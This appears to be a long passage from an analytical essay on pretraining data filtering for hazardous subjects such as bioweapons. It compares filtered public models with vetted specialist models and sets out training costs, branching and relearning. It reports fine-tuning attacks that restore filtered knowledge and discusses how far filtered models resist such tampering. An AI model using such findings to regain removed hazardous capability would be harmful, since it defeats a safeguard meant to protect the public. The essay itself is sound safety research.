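O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the material is easy to find, a person could search for it directly, so the model adds little. This is fair for their own test, in which a single abstract contains the answer and a layperson could spot it. It is less convincing for current AI agents, which can read many papers on one problem and work out how they fit together, as a layperson can't. The test doesn't measure whether a filtered model could do that in a subject it wasn't trained on. It might lack the background knowledge to tell a sound method from a bad one, or it might pick up what it needs as it reads.

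Rathi and Radford expect filtering to make monitoring easier even then, because a model that has to learn a subject on the spot must do much of its reasoning in writing, which the developer's classifiers can inspect.

### Anthropic's pair

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. They filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained pairs of models from scratch.

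The team compared classifiers on synthetic test documents. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what counts as harmful. It had an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a far smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, that scored 0.94.

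The team also ran the two classifiers in sequence, with Sonnet second. Models trained on data filtered this way knew slightly more about the weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used to compare the classifiers. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its classifier's accuracy alone. Even a developer with no interest in serving specialists has to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, at least at small scale, and compare them.

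In each pair, the team kept the number of examples in the filtered and unfiltered datasets equal by replacing harmful documents with others from a larger pool. Any difference between the two models therefore comes from the content of their training data rather than the amount. This design suits a developer with spare text. A developer that already trains on all the good text it can find would have to repeat some of it, as O'Brien's team did, or accept a smaller dataset for the public model.

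With the filter at the chosen threshold, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of a third, again counting from 25%:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered models showed no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or harmless chemistry and biology. Their mathematics results were noisy, better than the unfiltered model's at some filtering thresholds and worse at others. Overly aggressive filtering reduced performance most in harmless chemistry and biology.

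The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so a third of its advantage is less than three points. This may explain why Anthropic's public position on filtering seemed to change within a year. Jerry Wei's later remark about relatively small effects could describe the same result from the perspective of someone who needed a filter they could rely on. Chen and colleagues describe their model's size only as "medium". They left resistance to fine-tuning for future work, so their pair of models provides evidence about parity but not tamper-resistance.

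### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both teams had to keep or discard each document whole. In the web corpus used by Rathi and Radford, whose stand-in subject was medicine, about 77% of documents contained some medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still misses the medical sentences scattered through the other documents.

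To filter tokens, the researchers first needed examples of medical and non-medical ones. They applied a sparse autoencoder to Google's Gemma 2, a language model that had already been trained. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a single topic. The researchers selected 600 features related to medicine and marked every token that strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counts as medical and not just the last word. They trained a small classifier that needs little compute on these examples and ran it over the corpus. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word such as "virus" can be a medical term or a computing term.

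The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, models trained on data filtered by either method scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Their written answers to patients' questions were also much worse than the unfiltered model's, especially after token filtering. For example, when asked how adults get botulism, one token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

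The slowdowns of about 30 times for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token filtering come from these largest models, and both had grown steadily with model size. Such large numbers come partly from the way loss falls during training. Rathi and Radford assume that the loss of the unfiltered models follows a power law, falling in proportion to C^−α, where C is compute and α is a small constant. For two models trained with equal compute, it follows that

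slowdown = (loss of the filtered model / loss of the unfiltered model)^(1/α).

If α is 0.05, for example, a filtered model whose loss is 20% higher has a slowdown of about 38, and one whose loss is 55% higher has a slowdown of about 6,400. Under this formula, the slowdown can grow even when the gap in loss doesn't, because the unfiltered loss shrinks as models get larger and the same gap then makes a larger ratio. Glarou and Jaggi trained their own document-filtered models at four sizes up to one billion parameters. They measured how low a probability each model assigned to the correct answers to medical questions, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was about the same at every size.

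The slowdown measures how little medicine a model knows on release, and is a much weaker guide to how hard the model would be to teach. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests at 1.8 billion parameters, document-filtered models needed 1.5 times as much medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as models that had gone through RMU, a standard method of post-hoc unlearning. Models trained with the medical tokens hidden needed 13 times as much as the RMU models. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models caught up after 130,000 tokens at the smallest size and 100,000 at the largest, although the largest had nine times as many parameters. For token filtering, the figure rose from 160,000 to 230,000. All four figures are of the same order, despite what one might infer from the slowdown.

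Neighbouring biology pays part of the price. Rathi and Radford found a slight loss on biology questions after token filtering and none on other sciences or the humanities. When they varied the strictness of both filters, token filtering did less damage to biology for the same damage to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's figures for their largest models give an idea of the proportions. They show the increase in error on the correct answers, compared with an unfiltered model:

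| Subject | Document filter | Token filter |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Biology | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Other subjects | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Both filters reduced ability in biology about a third as much as in medicine. Users of the public model who study biology would notice a filter this strong, and specialists with the unfiltered model would regain ability in ordinary biology as well as in the restricted subject.

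The choice of filter also affects how well the public model refuses. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model, which was trained with medical tokens hidden, declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones, which would frustrate public users. But models trained with token filtering were bad at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer that filtered several subjects might find it hard to teach the model a different response to each.

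Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through pretraining. If the two models shared an unfiltered start to pretraining to save money, the public model's protection would therefore be considerably weaker. They could share a filtered start instead, but that is already a form of branching.

### From small twins to frontier models

Three teams with different filters and different data found little or no difference in ability between filtered and unfiltered models outside the filtered subject and closely related ones. This is expected, since the two models in each pair share most of their training text. A developer that pretrained twice would have little reason to fear that its specialist would be worse than its public model at writing, common sense or general knowledge.

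The teams compared their models at an early stage. O'Brien's models had no instruction training, and Rathi and Radford's had only light instruction training. Frontier models get much of their skill at programming, research and long tasks from post-training, which might erase small differences between the paired models or widen them. The tests were also short and text-only, so they left out much of the work that requires a specialist model.

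Filtering may work differently for frontier models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. They also found that even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering noticeably weaker. Their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer building the most capable model has no better model to label its data, and Rathi and Radford leave open how much weaker the labelling model can be than the model being trained.

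It is also unclear how far the results extend to other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, that a model can pick up almost anywhere. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same design to models of protein sequences. None of the pairs described here tested a filter for hacking material. Breaking into software depends partly on knowing facts about particular systems and partly on reading code well. A filter could remove published exploits, but a public model that people use for programming would still need to understand how software goes wrong.

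## The cost of a second pretraining run at the frontier

The price of an extra version of a frontier model depends mainly on how much arithmetic a training run takes. Engineers estimate this with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

When a network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as that, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many sub-networks. A router activates only a few of these for each token, so only the activated parameters count toward the total.

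For each of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, this comes to

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations.

### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money as follows:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs achieve only a fraction of that speed, called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. O'Brien's team used 128 H100s for five days, or about 15,400 GPU-hours, which implies a higher utilisation of 42%.

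GPU rental prices vary widely. Akash Network, a company that rents out GPUs, reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $1.60 in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100 and some cheaper models. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour per H100 for capacity that customers book and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated this October). At $2.35 an hour, a second *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $36,000, and even at Amazon's price it would cost only $92,000.

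The best-documented frontier case is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour.

| | *Deep Ignorance* model | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2.3 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^26 |
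| H100-hours | 15,400 | 246 million |
| Cost at $1.60 an hour | $25,000 | $390 million |
| Cost at $2.35 an hour | $36,000 | $580 million |

The two figures for Grok 4 imply a utilisation of 57%, which is high. At the 42% O'Brien's team achieved, the same computation would take about 340 million hours and cost $790 million at the higher price. A reasonable range for repeating Grok 4 is therefore $400 million to $800 million.

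Newer models have probably cost more, but their developers don't publish the figures. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during training. They found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Starting from Grok 4's cost, another year and a half of growth at that rate would put a frontier run at about $1.8 billion now. But the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database was still in the hundreds of millions in July 2026, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The examples below use $500 million, though the newest models may have cost a few times that.

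### Whether a developer could afford it

Roland and colleagues describe a separate model for each capability profile as prohibitively expensive at frontier scale. But a single extra model seems affordable given what the largest companies now spend. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $500 million training run would be 5% of that, or a little over 1% of a year's spending at the same rate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold each year. If the cost of a training run grows more slowly than that, as it did in Cottier's data, a second run will take up a shrinking share of the budget.

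A company may find it harder to get the chips for a second run than the money. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from SemiAnalysis, reported in 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Anthropic blamed the fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Its revenue that quarter was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure costs, so $500 million of compute diverted from customers might otherwise have brought in about $860 million. That is a crude average, because some of the compute went to research and earned nothing directly, but it suggests the rental price understates what a second run costs a company short of chips.

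A second run also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. A developer with only one large enough cluster would have to train the two models one after the other, so one group of customers would wait three to five months longer than the other.

### What the second run repeats and what it shares

The final training run is a fairly small part of what a company spends on developing models. Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, so the final run made up at least a quarter of the total. Denain and Wu have since used companies' actual spending to estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when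 they went public in January 2026. MiniMax's share is high partly because of a family of video models, and it falls to about 12% without them.

The rest of the budget goes on smaller-scale trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. The developer can reuse nearly all of this work for a specialist model. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce a model for a fraction of the original cost. A developer making a second version of its own model is even better placed, because it already has the code, the settings, the sorted data and a record of what went wrong. Staff costs hardly double either. Including shares given to employees, they made up 29% to 49% of the cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

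The developer has to run pretraining, midtraining and post-training separately for each model. The weight changes made in post-training can't simply be copied from one model to the other, because different pretraining gives them different weights. The developer can reuse the training tasks and grading software, but has to repeat the computation. It also has to repeat its safety tests, and test the specialist more thoroughly, because a reassuring result for the filtered model is little evidence that the specialist is safe.

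Post-training used to be a minor expense, but reinforcement learning has changed that. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in late 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that this training took 1% to 30% as many operations as training the base model. The share has grown since then. According to Epoch AI, developers in early 2025 were increasing their reinforcement-learning compute so fast that they expected to reach the limits of their infrastructure within one or two years. Epoch AI also reports that GPT-5 used less training compute overall than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had shifted its effort towards post-training.

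An operation in reinforcement learning also costs more than one in pretraining, because the model spends most of its time writing out attempts, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation at this stage, 5% to 20% and 1% to 10%. Using the geometric mean of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning needs about two times as much GPU time as one in pretraining for the first range, and about seven times as much for the second. At the lower figure, reinforcement learning with 30% of the operations of pretraining would add almost 70% to the cost of pretraining.

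### The bill for two profiles and for five

Let C be the cost of pretraining one model and N the number of capability profiles the developer wants to offer, including the public one. With branching, each profile needs further training that costs a fraction b of C. With removable modules, one run produces every profile and costs (1 + e)C, where e is small.

For b, 0.1 is a reasonable illustration, since midtraining in *Deep Ignorance* was a tenth as long as the pretraining before it. An e of 0.1 is probably too high, because Roland and colleagues trained their modular models within the compute budget of one ordinary run, which is how they arrive at a fivefold saving for five profiles. With C at $500 million, the costs are:

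| | Formula | Two profiles | Five profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | N × C | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Branches | C + N × b × C | $600 million | $750 million |
| Removable modules | C × (1 + e) | $550 million | $550 million |

The formula for branches includes the cost of further training for the public model. If that model needs none, the developer saves the cost of one branch, which is $50 million here. Branching is cheaper than separate runs when b is below 1 − 1/N, which is half a pretraining run for two profiles and 80% of one for five. Modules are cheaper than branches when e is less than N × b. For two profiles, modules and branches are close enough in cost that the developer should choose between them on other grounds, such as how well each method works. For all 32 combinations of five restricted subjects, separate runs would cost $16 billion and branches $2.1 billion.

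Post-training changes these proportions. If it costs a fraction p of C for each network, the three formulas become

separate runs: N × (1 + p) × C

branches: C + N × (b + p) × C

removable modules: C × (1 + e + p).

If post-training costs half as much as pretraining (p = 0.5), five separate models cost 7.5C and five branches cost 4C. Branching then costs 53% as much as separate runs, compared with 30% without post-training. The branches share only the pretraining, so the proportional saving shrinks as a developer spends more on reinforcement learning. A branch that could reuse the public model's post-training would avoid this, but the developer would have to add the restricted knowledge without damaging the model's existing skills.

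Modules cost 1.6C on the same assumption, however many profiles there are. This holds only if one round of post-training can serve every profile, and if that training doesn't carry restricted knowledge into the shared weights.

### Serving a specialist that few people use

Running the specialist model adds to the cost of training it. PitchBook (2026), an investment-research firm, explains why a model costs much less per answer when many people use it at once. The hardware reads the entire model from memory to generate each token. Providers therefore process many users' requests together in a batch, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for every user in it. Fifty users in a batch share the cost of that reading, but if a virologist is the only user, the virologist or the developer pays for all of it.

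A frontier model needs a lot of hardware even when it is idle. One of Nvidia's large systems links 72 GPUs in a single rack. Sarı's median price for the newest generation of chips was $5.45 an hour in November, though that group includes a consumer graphics card and is only a rough guide to the price of a rack. Renting one all year would cost

72 × $5.45 × 8,760 hours ≈ $3.4 million.

Split among 3,000 vetted users, the rent is about $1,150 each per year. At Mythos's current price of $40 per million output tokens, each user would have to generate about 29 million tokens a year to cover it, or about 86 billion in total. Someone who runs an AI agent all day could use that many, but someone who asks an occasional question about a virus would use far fewer.

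The developer will probably need more than one rack, both for reliability and to handle demand during researchers' working hours. It could save money by running the specialist only at certain times or by making users wait while a batch fills up, though the wait would be tolerable for long analyses and irritating in conversation. But even ten racks would cost only $34 million a year, about 7% of the price of the training run. The cost of idle hardware is therefore a weak objection to building a single specialist at the frontier, but a serious one for a developer with dozens of variants or a small company whose training run cost less than a year's rent on one rack.

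### Falling behind the public model

Fable and Mythos are the same network, so every upgrade to Fable also upgrades Mythos. A developer with two separately trained models would have to do the work twice for every upgrade, and would be tempted to prioritize the public model because it has far more customers.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-Rosalind suggests that a specialist model can quickly fall behind the public one. Within weeks of releasing GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI had a newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the number in the specialist's name still refers to the general model it is built on, biologists were already using an older model than the public was. A separately pretrained specialist would be harder to keep current than GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI makes by further training an existing model.

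Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. If that continues, a six-month-old specialist will have had less than half the training compute of a new public model, and a year-old specialist about a fifth. Better training methods would widen the ability gap further. A vetted virologist would have to choose between an older model that knows the restricted subject and a newer one that reasons and programs better. The paired models in *Deep Ignorance* performed almost equally on general tasks, but an older specialist would lag behind the public model on those tasks even if nothing went wrong in training.

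A developer that has only improved its post-training can upgrade the specialist without new pretraining by repeating the post-training stage on it, which costs p × C, or $250 million in the example above. A developer that adopts filtering for the first time can keep its last unfiltered model as the specialist. This adds no training cost and gives vetted users an up-to-date model for a few months, but the developer again faces the problem of replacing it at the next public release.

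### A smaller specialist

A developer could also save money by making the specialist smaller. Developers usually scale parameters and training tokens together, and training compute is roughly proportional to their product. A specialist with a tenth of each would therefore need a hundredth of the compute, which would cost about $5 million instead of $500 million. It would also run on less hardware, so low usage would be less of a problem.

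Developers already train smaller versions of their models for the public. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and GPT-4o mini between 1 × 10^24 and 1 × 10^25. Going by the middle of those ranges, the smaller model used about a seventh of the compute. A specialist made on the same scale would cost roughly $70 million.

The saving sacrifices parity in both senses. The specialist would be worse than the public model at programming, statistics and long tasks, and it would probably know less about the restricted subject than a full-sized unfiltered model would. Cutting training tokens is particularly risky for knowledge, as the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model's weak WMDP score suggests.

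A smaller specialist model could score almost as well as a larger one on a benchmark and still save experts far less time. Mythos 5.2 scored less than three points higher than Opus 5.5 at protein design, but it saved experts nearly twice as much work in Anthropic's trials.

Vetted users might do better with both models. The full-sized public model could plan the work, write the code and query the small specialist whenever it needed virology information. Since a filtered model can use information it is given, this could work for well-defined questions. It would work less well when the public model lacked the virology knowledge to recognise that a query was needed.

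### When the full price is worth paying

Roland and colleagues regard separately trained models as the gold standard for access control. The public model never trains on whatever the filter caught, so the developer doesn't have to rely on unlearning to remove that knowledge or on a module to contain it. The specialist model learns the restricted subject alongside everything else, and some evidence suggests that early exposure to a subject helps a model retain it.

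Branching from a filtered base protects the public model as well as a second pretraining run does, because the public model's training data is the same in both cases. A second run might produce a better specialist, but with two profiles and b at 0.1, it would cost a developer 0.8C more, or $400 million, before any difference in post-training.

A second pretraining run could be worth the money if vetted users did very valuable work, such as developing vaccines during a pandemic, and a specialist made by branching were noticeably worse at it. It would also make sense for a small developer, for whom the second run costs less than a researcher's salary. For a frontier company, the decision depends on how well a finished model can learn a subject that its pretraining left out.

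## Returning a filtered subject to a finished language model

In O'Brien's branching proposal, the filtered public model would serve more than 99% of users. O'Brien guesses that it might be useful up to the first year of a PhD, which is enough for nearly all of these users. The specialist branch would be trained on the removed documents and any other sensitive material the developer has. Only people who register in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

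Returning a filtered subject to a finished model requires that the model can learn the whole subject after pretraining, with little compute and without getting much worse at everything else. O'Brien expects that it can learn the subject given enough data, although his own team's filtered models resisted training on 300 million tokens of it.

### Teaching Rust to a filtered model

In the most direct test of late learning, Marosi and Antal filtered out Rust, a programming language. Rust is harmless, and practical ability in it is easy to check because a compiler either accepts a program or rejects it.

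The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters on about 3.9 billion tokens of web text, of which Rust made up 0.22%. For one model, they removed Rust documents until about 3% of the Rust text was left. They then trained both models on 0.5 billion tokens of the unfiltered corpus that neither had been trained on before. They kept each model's learning rate and optimizer state (the running averages from recent steps that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight). They tested each model with ten attempts at each of 212 small programming tasks.

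| Rust code that compiled | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 17.6% | 44.7% |
| After 0.5 billion more tokens | 37.4% | 41.1% |

The remaining difference is within the margin of error. The scores converged partly because the unfiltered model's score fell, and that drop may be noise. Measured against the unfiltered model's original score of 44.7%, the filtered model closed 73% of the gap.

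Most of the progress came early. The filtered model had predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, and the unfiltered model 76%. Training on 9.4 million tokens of ordinary web text closed half of this gap, which is about 2% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. Only about 21,000 of the 9.4 million tokens were Rust, equivalent to a few dozen pages of code.

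The filtered model had a head start, because the filter had missed 259,000 tokens of Rust in its original training data. But a head start doesn't seem necessary. Marosi and Antal also trained twelve smaller models, with 20 million to 300 million parameters, on data from which they had removed all the documents they had labelled as astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of these models closed half the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the subject text that a model trained from scratch needs, and this percentage didn't depend on model size.

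The extra training was 13% as long as the training before it, close to the 10% assumed in the estimate for a branch above. This is encouraging for O'Brien's proposal, but it comes from one run with an immature model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were about the same size and were trained on 140 times as much text. Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing. Marosi and Antal also returned Rust at its natural rate within the general corpus, whereas a developer in a hurry would train on a much higher concentration of the removed documents.

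### Why the subject comes back quickly

Marosi and Antal's explanation is that as a model learns from the rest of its corpus, it also learns much of what the missing subject requires, so it needs less of the missing text to catch up.

Researchers used the capitals of countries to test how much training it takes to restore a withheld subject. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on sentences that named capitals, but removed the training signal for predicting those names. They then restored the signal at six points in training and measured how many tokens each model needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. From the last three points, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that a normal model needs from scratch, and the other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. From the three earlier points, neither model reached that accuracy in the time allowed.

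A control experiment paired each country with the wrong capital. The false list took only 1.3 times as many tokens to learn as the true one when training started from scratch, but 12 times as many when it started from the final point. If the model had merely become a faster learner, it should have learned both lists quickly, so it had evidently picked up a good deal about the true capitals without any direct training on them.

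Across their chess, web-text and molecule experiments, the data needed to restore a skill roughly followed

share of the data needed from scratch ≈ 0.3 × 10^(−s).

Here s is how far, in log odds, a normally trained model at the same stage of general progress exceeds the target level of skill. Suppose the target is for a chess model to put 60% of its probability on legal replies to check. If a normal model at that stage is also at 60%, s is 0, and the filtered model needs about 30% of the data. If the normal model is at 80%, s is about 1, and the filtered model needs about 3%. For each unit of s, the data needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text, but only fourfold for strings that describe molecules.

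This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering grows stronger with scale, because a larger filtered model can be further behind an unfiltered one and still be easier to bring level. Their slowdown measures only how far behind the filtered model is. In chess, that gap also widened with general progress. The odds that a model would choose a legal reply to check rose fivefold for models trained on such positions, but only 1.5-fold for models that weren't. The same progress made the gap easier to close. Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning attacks restored medical ability with less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens, and that share fell as their models grew.

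The resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is harder to explain. Marosi and Antal note that the attack was a far smaller share of those models' pretraining than the extra training was for their own Rust model. But the attack's 300 million tokens were still about thirty times the 9.4 million that closed half the Rust gap, and very few of those 9.4 million were Rust. The subject probably matters. Rust shares much of its logic with other programming languages, so a model that knows them has little left to learn. WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts, which a model may be unable to infer from the rest of biology. Virology will probably take longer to return than Rust did, perhaps much longer.

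### Whether late learning is as good as early learning

Training a branch also has to teach the model the subject well. In March 2026 a team at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, published results suggesting that models learn a subject better when it is included from the start. The team pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. It also used three specialised collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, mathematical proofs and music in symbolic notation. The team trained some models on a collection only in fine-tuning, after pretraining. For others, it also mixed the collection in throughout pretraining, as up to 5% of the text. At 5%, pretraining covered the whole collection about 33 times. In fine-tuning, the team could repeat the collection for every model until the model's error on unseen text stopped falling.

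Models that met the subject early finished with lower error in all three:

| Advantage of early mixing | Music | Proofs | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in final loss | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Factor by which it reduced the pretraining needed | 1.75 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed | 81% | 133% | 23% |

In music, a model exposed to the subject early needed about 114 billion tokens of pretraining to match one pretrained on 200 billion and exposed to the subject late. By this measure, a specialist trained on the subject late has the equivalent of 57% of the pretraining of one trained on it throughout. The figure is 71% in chemistry, the closest of the three subjects to a real hazard. Early mixing also raised multiple-choice test scores by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory.

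Filtering may make late learning even harder. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, the DatologyAI team varied the share of ordinary Japanese in the pretraining text. As that share fell from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of seeing translations early rose from about 2% to 5%. The benefit also grew with model size. A thorough hazard filter removes some of the neighbouring science along with the hazardous material, so the filtered model is in a similar position to one that has seen little Japanese.

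But these results depend heavily on the collections being small. After roughly five passes in fine-tuning, the models began to memorise the text instead of learning from it, and their error on unseen text rose. The text could be repeated many more times when the repetitions were spread through general text. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, about 40 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. A developer with that much text doesn't need to repeat it. The Rust model's extra training didn't repeat any text either, which may be one reason it caught up so well.

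Truly hazardous material might fill far less than 40 billion tokens, which would make repetition a problem again. Even then, early exposure isn't always best. When the team cut the music collection to 30 million tokens, adding it only during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than mixing it in from the start.

### Keeping general ability

Besides limiting forgetting, replay can help a model learn the new subject. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and 4 million tokens of a target subject. Without replay, a model would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target text to do as well as one with replay. In ordinary fine-tuning on code, it would have needed only 1.09 times as much.

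Replay, which mixes general text into the fine-tuning data, was most useful when the model had seen none of the target subject in pretraining, as is roughly true of a filtered model. In Kotha and Liang's code experiment, it stopped helping when three quarters of the target text had already appeared in pretraining. They also taught more Basque to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that had probably seen little of it, and adding general web text improved its accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. In the DatologyAI experiments, using general text for 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data slowed memorisation but did not eliminate the advantage of early exposure.

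*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* compares a mixture of 20% code and 80% general text with a complete switch to code. After fine-tuning, models trained on the mixture were better at code and at predicting general text. A mixture with 12% mathematics had the same advantage over mathematics alone. Some of the code mixture's advantage may come from its earlier start, because it was introduced after 12.6 billion tokens of a 128-billion-token run, and the switch to pure code came only after 83 billion. Still, in further tests, specialised text introduced late worked best as a small share of the mixture.

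A developer should therefore spread the removed documents thinly through general text, which makes the branch's training longer. If restricted material makes up 20% of the mixture, training on 10 billion tokens of virology takes 50 billion tokens in total. For a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, that is a tenth as many tokens as pretraining.

Existing specialist models suggest how much a branch might forget. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by further pretraining general models. Average scores can hide forgetting, because a newly learned fact offsets a lost one. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the questions a model answered correctly before the extra training and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from guessing.

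Forgetting was low to moderate across most kinds of knowledge, but worse in the mathematics models and milder in larger models. The code models also became worse at following instructions. When asked who was president of the United States, one might answer and then add code. Ordinary post-training would probably correct this, but it might not restore lost facts. A specialist made this way would be close to the public model in general ability, though not identical.

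### Reusing the public model's post-training

O'Brien's plan puts each branch through post-training separately, which is expensive now that reinforcement learning takes so much compute. Because the branches start from the same base, the developer may be able to do it once. Training on restricted text changes the base's weights in one way, and post-training changes them in another. Adding both changes to the base gives

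specialist = base + (restricted − base) + (public − base),

where "restricted" is the base after continued pretraining on the removed documents and "public" is the base after post-training. Each term is a full set of weights, and the sum requires no further training.

In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained the Llama 3.1 base models on a document about a subject the models didn't know, then added the weight changes from Meta's existing post-training.

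| Test | 8B, ordinary | 8B, combined | 70B, ordinary | 70B, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the new document | 0% | 76.7% | 0% | 76.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.4% | 69.3% | 83.4% | 82.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.5% | 60.4% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 67.9% | 56.5% | 75.7% | 71.3% |

The combined models kept almost all their general knowledge, but the smaller one lost a good deal of its skill with code and tools. A vetted researcher would want those skills. The new subject was also only a single document with 60 questions. Adding a whole field would change the weights far more and might interfere more with post-training.

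In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used the same arithmetic to give models false beliefs and new values. They trained an adapter on the base model and added it to the finished model, a procedure they call grafting. Grafting false facts into a 14-billion-parameter model lowered its average score on a set of capability tests only from 78.9 to 78.1. Training the finished model directly until it held the beliefs about as strongly lowered the score to 66.3. Grafting also worked on a 284-billion-parameter model.

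Nutter and colleagues also compared grafting with training the base model and then post-training it. The fully trained model solved 92% of a set of school mathematics problems, the grafted model solved 65%, and a control model without the new material solved 82%. On a broader average of capability tests, the grafted model did at least as well as the others. They used 200,000 examples for post-training, a small fraction of what a commercial developer would use, so the results may differ at full scale.

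Grafting probably has another drawback for a specialist. Nutter and colleagues suggest that it may fail when later training depends on something the model has already learned. Reinforcement learning on virology problems is probably an example, because a filtered model would rarely solve one and so would have few successes to learn from. A grafted specialist might therefore know virology without having practised using it. The developer could add a short round of specialist training afterwards, which should still cost less than repeating all of the training.

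In the cost example above, with branches at a tenth of pretraining and post-training at half, five full branches cost 4C, where C is the price of pretraining one model. If all five can share one round of post-training, the cost is

C + 0.5C + (5 × 0.1C) = 2C.

For two profiles, it falls from 2.2C to 1.7C, which saves $250 million if C is $500 million.

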